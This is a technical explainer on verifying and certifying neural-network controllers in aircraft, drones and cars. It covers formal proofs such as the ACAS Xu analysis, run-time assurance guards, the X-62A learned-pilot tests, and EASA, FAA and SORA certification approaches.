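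Bak and Tran instead worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, which counts as a near mid-air collision. They computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

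Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and replaying these cases without the rounding also produced near-collisions. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system's advice to turn brought it back. The properties that Katz and colleagues had proved did not rule this out.

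Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounding is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With the original networks, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

Simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were changing their vertical separation. The batches averaged 0.07 near-collisions each, so more than nine in ten had none. In all 150 million encounters, no drone faster than 343 feet per second had a near-collision.

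Another kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a drone is from steady hovering. Engineers look for such a function and prove that its value falls at every step from every state in a region. The drone must then settle into a hover whatever route it takes, so the proof doesn't need to follow its states through time. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 68 properties of this kind for a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and refuted the other 12. A small neural network stood in for the quadrotor's physics, so the value of the proofs depends on how accurate that approximation is.

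### Requirements that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu receives five numbers with a physical meaning, so engineers can describe "straight ahead and close" exactly. A driverless car's cameras produce a huge number of pixel values. To prove that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is crossing, engineers would need a formula that picks out every image showing a crossing pedestrian, in any clothes, light or weather. If they had one, the car could use it in place of the network, but no one can write such a formula for a crossing pedestrian or a closed lane.

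Researchers use two substitutes. One is to start from an image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes do not alter the network's answer:

if every pixel of x′ is within δ of the same pixel of x, then label(x′) = label(x)

Such a proof extends a person's judgement of one image to its close neighbours. In MetaRoom, these are the views from a camera that has moved about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a tiny angle. A car at 50 km/h travels that far in less than a millionth of a second. A similar proof about a recorded construction zone would not cover the same zone with the cones a metre further along, let alone an arrangement Waymo's cars had never encountered.

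The other substitute is an assumed model of perception. For the taxiing aircraft in the competition, a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof tool treats the generator and the controller as one network with these four inputs. The proof can then cover every position and heading in a region, but only for images the generator can produce, so it excludes wet taxiways if the generator cannot produce images of them.

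Farrell and colleagues count unpredictable surroundings and black-box components among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems. Research on verifying learned components is still fairly limited. Azaiez and colleagues reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 on formal methods for autonomous robots, and only 31 of them applied such methods to components like neural networks.

### Proofs about separate components

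Proofs about parts of a robot still narrow down what can go wrong. Suppose engineers prove that a car's braking controller always stops in time if the perception system reports the distance to an obstacle to within half a metre. The car can then hit that obstacle only if the reported distance was wrong by more than half a metre, or if the brakes or the road behaved differently from the model in the proof. Testers also know to measure how often the reported distance is wrong by more than half a metre.

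Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose developers took this approach. It follows pipes or cables on the seabed, where currents disturb it and sonar gives a poor picture. The developers verified parts of the control loop separately from the networks that interpret the sonar images, used simulation to check their models, and combined the evidence in a structured safety argument. Engineers can also prove properties only of a simpler guard that limits a controller, and leave the controller itself unproved.

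Components can each meet their own requirements and still fail together. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from the interaction between a new prediction method and an old rule about giving way, so separate proofs about each might not have revealed it. A requirement that the car not move off while the bus's stop arm is out would have applied to the two combined. It would have been easy to state, provided that the perception system reports the arm as simply "out" or "in".

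That works only if the values passing between components have a clear meaning. In a model trained end to end, no particular number inside the network has to stand for "stop arm out". Waymo's model produces maps and predictions, which give engineers some meaningful values to write requirements about, but a network that turned images directly into steering would give them almost none.

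## Limiting what a learned controller can do in operation

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can put a much simpler mechanism between it and the motors, an approach called run-time assurance. The mechanism passes on the controller's commands while the robot is safely within stated limits, and overrides them when the robot is about to cross one. Engineers can then know that a drone will stay inside a field without having to predict which way it will go round a tree.

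Run time assurance also works when the controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS needed only the aircraft's motion, a terrain map and the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, not the reason for the dive.

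### A complex controller with a simple backup

The oldest form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, has four parts. A complex controller, such as a neural network, produces an action. A monitor checks the robot's state. A backup controller, simple enough to verify, can carry out a safe manoeuvre such as braking to a hover. A switching rule connects one of the two controllers to the motors:

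if the backup could still keep the robot within its limits a moment from now, use the complex controller's action; otherwise use the backup's

The rule has to look ahead because a robot can be within its limits and already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the robot within its limits from then on.

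If the robot starts in a safe state, and the complex controller acts only when the next state will also be safe, then the backup is always available when needed. This argument holds for any neural network, however badly trained, but it depends on an accurate model of the robot's motion.

### Braking before a fence

Suppose a drone flies straight at a fence at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but only after a delay of 0.2 seconds. With speed v, delay τ and braking b, it needs

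d = vτ + v²/(2b) = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres

The guard must therefore act at least 12 metres before the fence. If it acts at 11 metres, the drone reaches the fence at about 3.2 metres per second.

At 20 metres per second the drone needs 44 metres to stop, so the switching rule has to use speed as well as position. A real guard also needs some margin. If it checks the drone 20 times a second, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers half a metre between checks, which raises the threshold from 12 to 12.5 metres. If the neural network might be accelerating the drone at 3 metres per second squared during the delay, the stopping distance grows from 12 to 13.3 metres, before adding the margin for checks.

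### Shields computed from a rule

Some limits concern the order of events. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write such rules in temporal logic, a notation in which G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment". A rule for school buses might be

G (arm out and car stopped → X car stopped)

which forbids the car to move off while the bus's stop arm is out.

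A computer then works out a guard, called a shield, from the rule and a rough model of the surroundings. The computer treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings are an opponent that can make any move the model allows. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It then also marks as lost every state from which no action is sure to keep the robot out of a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that keep the robot among the remaining states.

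For example, suppose a drone moves towards a fence in whole squares and can change its speed by one square per step before each move. At a speed of three with two free squares left, it has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer avoid the fence. Slowing to two uses up both squares, and slowing to one at the next step takes it into the fence. If it has six free squares left at the same speed, the shield lets it slow down or hold its speed but not speed up.

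The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and replace only the unsafe actions. Either way, it can operate during training as well as in use. Its guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that can happen in the real surroundings. If pedestrians in the model never move faster than 2 metres per second, the guarantee does not cover a running child.

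### Barrier functions

Shields suit robots with a manageable number of distinct states and actions. For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the limit and zero at its edge. The action u must satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where x is the robot's state, f(x) is how the state would change without any control, and B(x)u is the effect of the action. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The inequality allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot shrink at all. Among the actions that satisfy it, the guard picks the one closest to what the learned controller commanded, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out:

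minimise over u: ‖u − u_learned‖²

For the drone and the fence, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left over after full braking. With v = 10, b = 5, α = 1 and acceleration a, the inequality becomes

−10 − 2a ≥ −h, or a ≤ (h − 10)/2

At 20 metres from the fence, h is 10, so the drone may hold its speed but not increase it. If it is still flying at 10 metres per second 15 metres away, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. A Simplex guard would do nothing until the last moment, then brake fully.

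For a complicated machine it is hard to find a function h that some available action can always satisfy. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid part of this difficulty by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the current state and taking the smallest margin along it as h. They then blend the two commands:

action = (1 − λ) × commanded action + λ × backup action, with λ = exp(−β·h)

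With β = 1, the backup has about 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 50% at a margin of 0.7 and all of it at the edge.

This method stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual fence. In September 2024 the researchers tested the method on the X-62A, a modified F-16, while a human pilot tried to break limits on position, altitude and g-force. The guard completed all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed inside its airspace, but the measured force exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

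*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a similar guard around a trained network in a simulation of the X-62A. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, did the same with real drones standing in for spacecraft, using a guard that enforced limits on position and velocity.

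### A safe distance between cars

A fence stands still, but a car in front may brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, includes a formula for the smallest safe gap, which *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives as

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car might accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

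Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

The formula works as a switching rule. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a car with a large enough gap may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. Once the gap is too small, it must begin a fixed "proper response" within the response time.

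The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the front car can brake no harder than 4, the gap falls to about 15 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 while the front car is on dry road, the gap rises to about 206 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) acknowledges that these parameters set the balance between safety and usefulness. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) doubts that people would want a car that always keeps the worst-case distance, and proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow regions with separate limits. The car then has to detect correctly which region it is in.

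RSS is also meant to ensure only that a car does not cause a crash, so a car that follows every rule can still be hit from behind.

### Learned pilots in a real fighter

Machine-learning agents have flown the two-seat X-62A since December 2022. The aircraft has a system of "safety trips", dating from the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot, according to the aviation publication The Air Current. Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

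The first campaign had 12 flights in 16 days against simulated opponents. Algorithms from four organisations flew (DARPA, 2023). Kohler reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the agents began practice dogfights with a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in about 1.1 seconds.

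Engineers could load a different agent in minutes. They could also fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credits this quick turnaround to the safety trips. A new agent may command different manoeuvres, but the limits, the recovery system and the safety pilot stay the same. The main argument for the aircraft's safety rests on those, so engineers do not have to remake that argument for every version. Without such safeguards, an update would require new evidence about the controller itself.

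Hobbs and colleagues caution that some confidence in the main controller is still needed even with a guard in place. The X-62A team tested its agents extensively in simulation before flying them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and the team added them before the live flights.

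Officials' statements about limit violations are favourable but incomplete. Kohler reports that during the dogfights the pilots never used the switch that disconnects the agent. According to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*, Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said that the campaign had no violations of the training rules, which codify safe conduct in practice fights. Neither statement includes the number of automatic safety trips. A trip can disconnect an agent before it breaks a rule, so the record could be clean because the agents kept well away from the limits or because the system stopped them many times. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, calls "near-zero safety violations" a top priority, which is an aim rather than a count. Officials also kept the results of the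 fights secret.

In autumn 2025, students at the school flew at least five agents that Lockheed Martin had trained to evade simulated missiles. The programme, Have Remy, covered more than 100 test points in about six flights. Most manoeuvres were familiar to the pilots, but according to Aerospace America, one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters, though the published accounts do not include the number of takeovers. These limits restrict what the aircraft may do to its crew and airframe but leave the choice of manoeuvre open, so they still allow considerable process uncertainty, as the odd left turn shows.

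Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the X-62A flew two more programmes in April 2026. In one, agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. The other tested enhanced safety rules for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set, but Kohler gives no results. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. DARPA (2026) announced that by July 2026 an agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, under human supervision.

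These flights took place under test conditions. Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. However, some aviation standards accept a verified guard around an unverified function.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Engineers can easily state a limit on altitude, but they have no formula for when a street is too unusual for a policy. Some monitors therefore estimate how far the present situation is from the training data. One method compares the network's internal values with those that the training images produced. Another runs several networks trained with different seeds and raises an alarm when their outputs diverge, since the outputs tend to be similar for familiar inputs and may differ for others. A third compares the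 robot's behaviour with what engineers expected. The Aviationist reports that in Have Remy, the students gave feedback on algorithms that measured how closely an agent's real flights matched its simulated ones.

Each method gives a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold for an alarm. Suppose they record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the fifth highest of those. A new successful run is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 100, so it has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This holds only if the new run takes place under the same conditions as the old ones. Engineers also can't tell from these runs how many failures the monitor will detect, because none of the 99 runs failed.

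Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deliveries would fail, and the monitor detects 90% of those failures but also flags 5% of the deliveries that would succeed. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about 73% of its alarms would be false.

Unnecessary interventions matter more in some systems than in others. Hobbs and colleagues note that a lift can reopen its doors unnecessarily without much trouble, because people can usually take the stairs. But one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its developers therefore asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these tests, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

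An alarm also has to come early enough for the backup to work. In the braking example, an alarm one second before the drone would reach the fence is too late, because the drone is 10 metres away and needs 12 metres to stop. The monitor may also raise an alarm at an unfamiliar but harmless scene, such as a street with new Christmas lights, or miss a dangerous scene that looks ordinary. If a closed lane differs from an open one only by a single missing cone, the monitor's score may hardly change.

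### How guards fail

A guard's most serious weakness is that it may depend on the same faulty perception as the controller. If the drone's sensors overestimate the distance to the fence by 3 metres, a guard set to act at 12 metres acts when the drone is actually 9 metres away, and the drone reaches the fence at about 5.5 metres per second. In the worst case the guard causes the accident, which is why Auto GCAS has separate checks on its data. With a failed navigation unit, it could otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

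Independent sensors help when a limit depends on something simple to measure. An aircraft can measure its altitude and g-force without a neural network, which is one reason the X-62A's limits are easier to enforce than those of a car on a street. A rule against entering a closed lane is useless if the car has not recognised the closure, and Waymo gave this as one possible reason its cars entered construction zones. A separate radar could detect a truck in the lane but could not identify a row of cones as a lane closure.

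Stopping, the usual backup for cars and quadrotors, can be dangerous. A car that stops on a railway crossing is worse off than one that keeps going, and a stationary car in a fast freeway lane endangers the people behind it. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup may be to circle in clear airspace. The equivalent for a car might be to pull onto an empty hard shoulder, but many roads don't have a hard shoulder.

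Limits that are wide enough to be safe can make a robot useless. With the braking and delay from the fence example, the Delft racing drone would need about 85 metres of clear space ahead at its top speed of 28 metres per second, so it could not race indoors. If a car keeps a 40-metre gap on a busy road, other drivers tend to move into it, and the car has to drop back each time. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements with this in mind: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller margins but gives less protection.

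A guard that switches abruptly may alternate rapidly between the learned controller and the backup, which wears out parts and alarms passengers. Keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met reduces the switching. Blending is smoother, but when the X-62A's pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have damped the motion by giving the guard more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some.

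A guard can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. If an obstacle stands exactly between a drone and its target, the permitted action closest to "fly forward" may be to hover in front of the obstacle indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and paths that run off without bound. A filter can cause all three even when the controller would reach its target without it.

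The guard's own actions can cause distribution shift for a learned controller. After an emergency stop, the policy resumes control in a position it may never have encountered in training, and its next command may trigger the guard again. Alshiekh and colleagues propose keeping the shield active during training, which lets the policy learn in the situations that the shield's corrections create.

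## Certifying aircraft and drones with learned parts

An aviation authority must approve an airliner's design, including its software, before the aircraft may carry passengers. Flight tests cannot come close to demonstrating the usual target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, so authorities judge software largely by how a company developed it. The company must show that every piece of code is there for a known reason. Nobody can do that for the parameters of a neural network, which helps explain why, in 2024, Colonel Valpiani saw no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

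Most companies follow DO-178C, a joint US and European standard from 2011. It sets a number of objectives for the developers to meet, depending on the worst effect that a software failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect |
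| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | every statement and decision |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly heavier workload | 26 | no requirement |
| E | None | 0 | no requirement |

### From requirement to code

Suppose that a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can turn them directly into code:

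if height < 500 and the gear is up, sound the warning

Developers record which requirement each piece of code serves and which code implements each requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. For a warning that sounds when the aircraft is low with its landing gear up, three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (silence) and high with the gear up (silence).

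Engineers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests ran. Suppose a programmer forgot to delete a line that silences the warning whenever a maintenance switch is on. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on and the line never runs. The gap in coverage reveals the line, and the engineers must delete it or explain why it is there.

### Why the method fails for a trained network

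Suppose a network has to find the runway in a camera image. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains what goes wrong at each stage. All three work for aerospace companies that want to use such networks.

A top-level requirement, such as a reported position within 10 metres of the true one, is easy to write, but no engineer can break it down into rules about pixels. The training images take the place of the detailed requirements, and they can contain patterns nobody intended the network to learn.

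The program that runs a neural network is ordinary code that multiplies and adds, and engineers can trace it to the requirement to carry out the network's calculation. But the network's behaviour comes from its parameters, and engineers cannot trace an individual parameter, such as one with the value 0.0371, to any particular requirement.

Engineers also learn much less from testing a network than from testing conventional code. They can test the gear warning at 400 feet and know what it will do at 300 feet, because the code treats all heights below 500 feet alike. They can't group images this way, because a network can give different answers for two images that look the same to a person, as the verification competition showed with traffic signs.

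Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless for a neural network. One image uses every multiplication in the network, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A stricter measure might require every ReLU unit to be on in one test and off in another. The two-unit network in the hand-written proof meets that requirement with two inputs, x = 0 and x = 1. A few inputs might do the same for a network of 300 units, but nearly all of its combinations of on and off would remain untested. An unintended function also has no line of code of its own. A drone that recognises racing gates by colour runs the same multiplications as one that recognises them by shape.

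Engineers disagree about whether randomness is part of the problem. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a page about the European half of the group writing a new standard, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because the model responds consistently to similar inputs. They are right that a frozen network can be fully repeatable, but their claim about similar inputs is too strong, because a very small change to the input can alter a network's answer.

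### Learning assurance

In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean published a report on a replacement called learning assurance. Its planned steps give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must also perform as required on new inputs (generalisation) and on slightly disturbed ones (robustness).

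Engineers traditionally draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the code, the component and the whole aircraft. Learning assurance adds a second V for the model, which makes a W. Developers write requirements for the model and for the software that handles its inputs and outputs. They collect and check data, train the model and verify it. Then they build the model into the aircraft's computers and test it as part of the system. DO-178C still applies to the code on those computers.

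All of this depends on the conditions the system is meant to work in. EASA calls these the "operational domain" for the whole system and the "operational design domain" for the learned part. For the runway finder, the domain might set limits on visibility, time of day, approach angle, distance, runway width and runway surface. If engineers divide each of these six into five ranges, they get 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations and have to decide how many images each one needs. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on how to derive the network's domain from assumptions about the whole system.

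Developers must show that their data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the domain. They must also keep the training and test data independent. If neighbouring frames from one landing are split between the two sets, the network will do well on the test partly because it was trained on nearly the same images.

EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. One standard limit, for n independent test images and 95% confidence, is

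true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 / (2n))

With 10,000 test images and a test error rate of 0.5%, the true error rate is at most about 1.7%. If the model makes no errors on the test, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit of 0.03%. These limits hold only if the test images resemble those the aircraft will meet. Even an error rate of 0.01% would mean 3.6 wrong answers an hour for a camera that takes ten images a second. One wrong answer need not endanger the aircraft, because other software can compare it with the answers for the images before and after. But test images alone fall far short of supporting a claim about a billion flight hours.

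Moving the model to the aircraft can introduce new errors. Developers train the model on powerful computers but often have to store its parameters with fewer digits on the aircraft, so 0.1234 might become 0.12. They must document such changes and demonstrate that the model still behaves as it did before. They must also record how they produced each version, from raw data to finished model, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source.

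### How much authority the system has

DO-178C's letters describe the consequences of a failure. EASA has a separate scale for how decisions are shared between people and machine, which EASA (2026) summarises for other aviation authorities. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the finer divisions:

| AI level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | collects and analyses information without a link to decisions |
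| 1A, 1B | assists a person; at 1B, this includes help with decisions |
| 2A, 2B | cooperates or collaborates with a person, and acts automatically under that person's oversight |
| 3A | decides and acts, but a person can override it |
| 3B | decides and acts, and nobody can override it |

A system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A warning system that only advises a pilot is at level 1, but wrong advice close to the ground could be catastrophic. A small survey drone that flies itself over an empty field is at level 3, but its failure might harm nobody.

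EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2. Companies may use it to prepare applications until formal rules exist, and it includes worked examples, such as a visual landing guide and an automatic taxiing system. At first, EASA will accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and only where the learned part does not need level A or B assurance, which are the levels required when a failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. The guidance does not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, like those of the racing drones, even for minor functions.

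### The European proposal

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it applies to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, generative AI and other techniques later.

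A company would have to assess ordinary failures and new hazards such as behaviour outside the operational domain. It would set measurable performance indicators and monitor them in service. EASA told Halldale that the rules would at first limit how critical a learned function may be.

The proposal would not allow continuous learning during operations in certified environments. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. The method requires this restriction because all its evidence describes one particular model and stops applying once the parameters change. On a strict reading, the restriction would also exclude a drone controller like Neural-Fly, which adjusts only a few weights in flight.

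The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety systems. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA is less strict. It asks for explanations that suit the purpose, with further safeguards where developers cannot fully explain the model. This is more workable, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever decides whether an explanation is good enough.

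Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will fit the general rules into the existing regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the European drone regulations among those to change. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the decision on the general rules for 2027, with work on some areas continuing into 2028.

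Guidance for more independent machines is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that adds reinforcement learning and level 3, including operations with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035 and 3B approvals around 2050, though these dates are forecasts, not legal limits.

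### A shared standard and an American objection

Aircraft makers sell worldwide and want one set of evidence that every authority will accept. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International has been writing a standard for learned systems, ED-324/ARP6983. The standard uses the W-shaped process. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

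The standard is late. The committee consulted on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By December 2026 the standard was still a draft, and the target had moved to 31 December. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part in this work but objects that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry in meetings that it wants to know a model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, its expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

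Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues support the FAA's position, because they showed that a good process does not guarantee one particular behaviour. But measurements on the finished model cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, and they are only as reliable as the data behind them. An authority therefore needs evidence about both the process and the finished model.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety starts with individual projects and leaves general rules for later. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose models are frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps learning during operation, and the first approvals will be for learned systems only. It recommends beginning with functions that can do little harm, and with lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also warns against talking about AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with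 designers and developers.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on American research from 2021 to 2024. It still finds uncertainty about how to use AI and machine learning systems and certify them with confidence, including for flight control and collision avoidance.

### What authorities have approved so far

The clearest case is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a slower calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because it is at level D. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance with its rules, which is only a step towards certifying a product. Cofer, one of the three people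 who reported the trial, works for Collins.

Daedalean came close to certifying a camera system that warns pilots of light aircraft about other traffic. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri in an interview at the Paris Air Show that year that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. Like the altitude adviser, the system assists a pilot who can ignore it.

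No authority appears to have certified a learned function whose failure could by itself bring down an aircraft. EASA was not accepting applications for such functions, the joint standard did not cover them, and the FAA was starting with the least critical functions. The small networks for ACAS Xu are not an exception, because the published standard for that system keeps the original tables. At EASA's conference in September 2026, one finalist in a competition for AI systems was a cockpit aid that helps crews organise information and compare options. According to Ryan, its maker stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

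Some small drones in everyday use already rely on learned functions whose failure can cause a crash, such as neural networks for avoiding obstacles. Operators of these drones usually don't need certified software, because drone rules control the risk in another way.

### Drones: evidence in proportion to the risk

European law divides drone flights into three categories. In the open category, a drone of less than 25 kilograms may fly within the pilot's sight, up to 120 metres high, without prior permission. In the certified category, which includes carrying passengers, the rules resemble those for other aircraft. Most advanced uses, such as deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, come under the specific category, where the operator must assess the risk and get authorisation.

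The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. In version 2.5, the operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A drone up to 3 metres across with a top speed of up to 35 metres per second is in class 1 over ground the operator keeps clear of other people, and in class 6 over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre. A parachute that makes a fall less dangerous can lower the class by one or two.

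The operator combines this with the chance of meeting other aircraft to get one of six assurance levels, from I to VI. If that chance is low, the flight over cleared ground is at level II and the flight over the suburb is at level V. A parachute that lowers the risk by two classes brings the suburban flight down to level III. The permitted rate of losing control of the drone is roughly once in 100 flight hours at level II, once in 1,000 at level III and once in 100,000 at level V.

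By the 3/n rule, an operator relying only on failure-free flights would need about 300 hours to support the level II rate for a learned controller at 95% confidence, 3,000 hours for level III and 300,000 for level V. A company could fly 300 hours in a few weeks, and a fleet could manage 3,000. At level V, where EASA expects the drone's design to have a type certificate, as for larger aircraft, most companies could not realistically fly enough hours to rely on testing alone. The same frozen policy, with the same test evidence, can therefore be acceptable over a field and unacceptable over a town.

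SORA also requires the operator to keep the drone from leaving its planned area, because a crowd or an airport may be nearby. The operator can meet this requirement with a separate device that cuts the motors at the boundary, without providing any evidence about the neural network that steers the drone.

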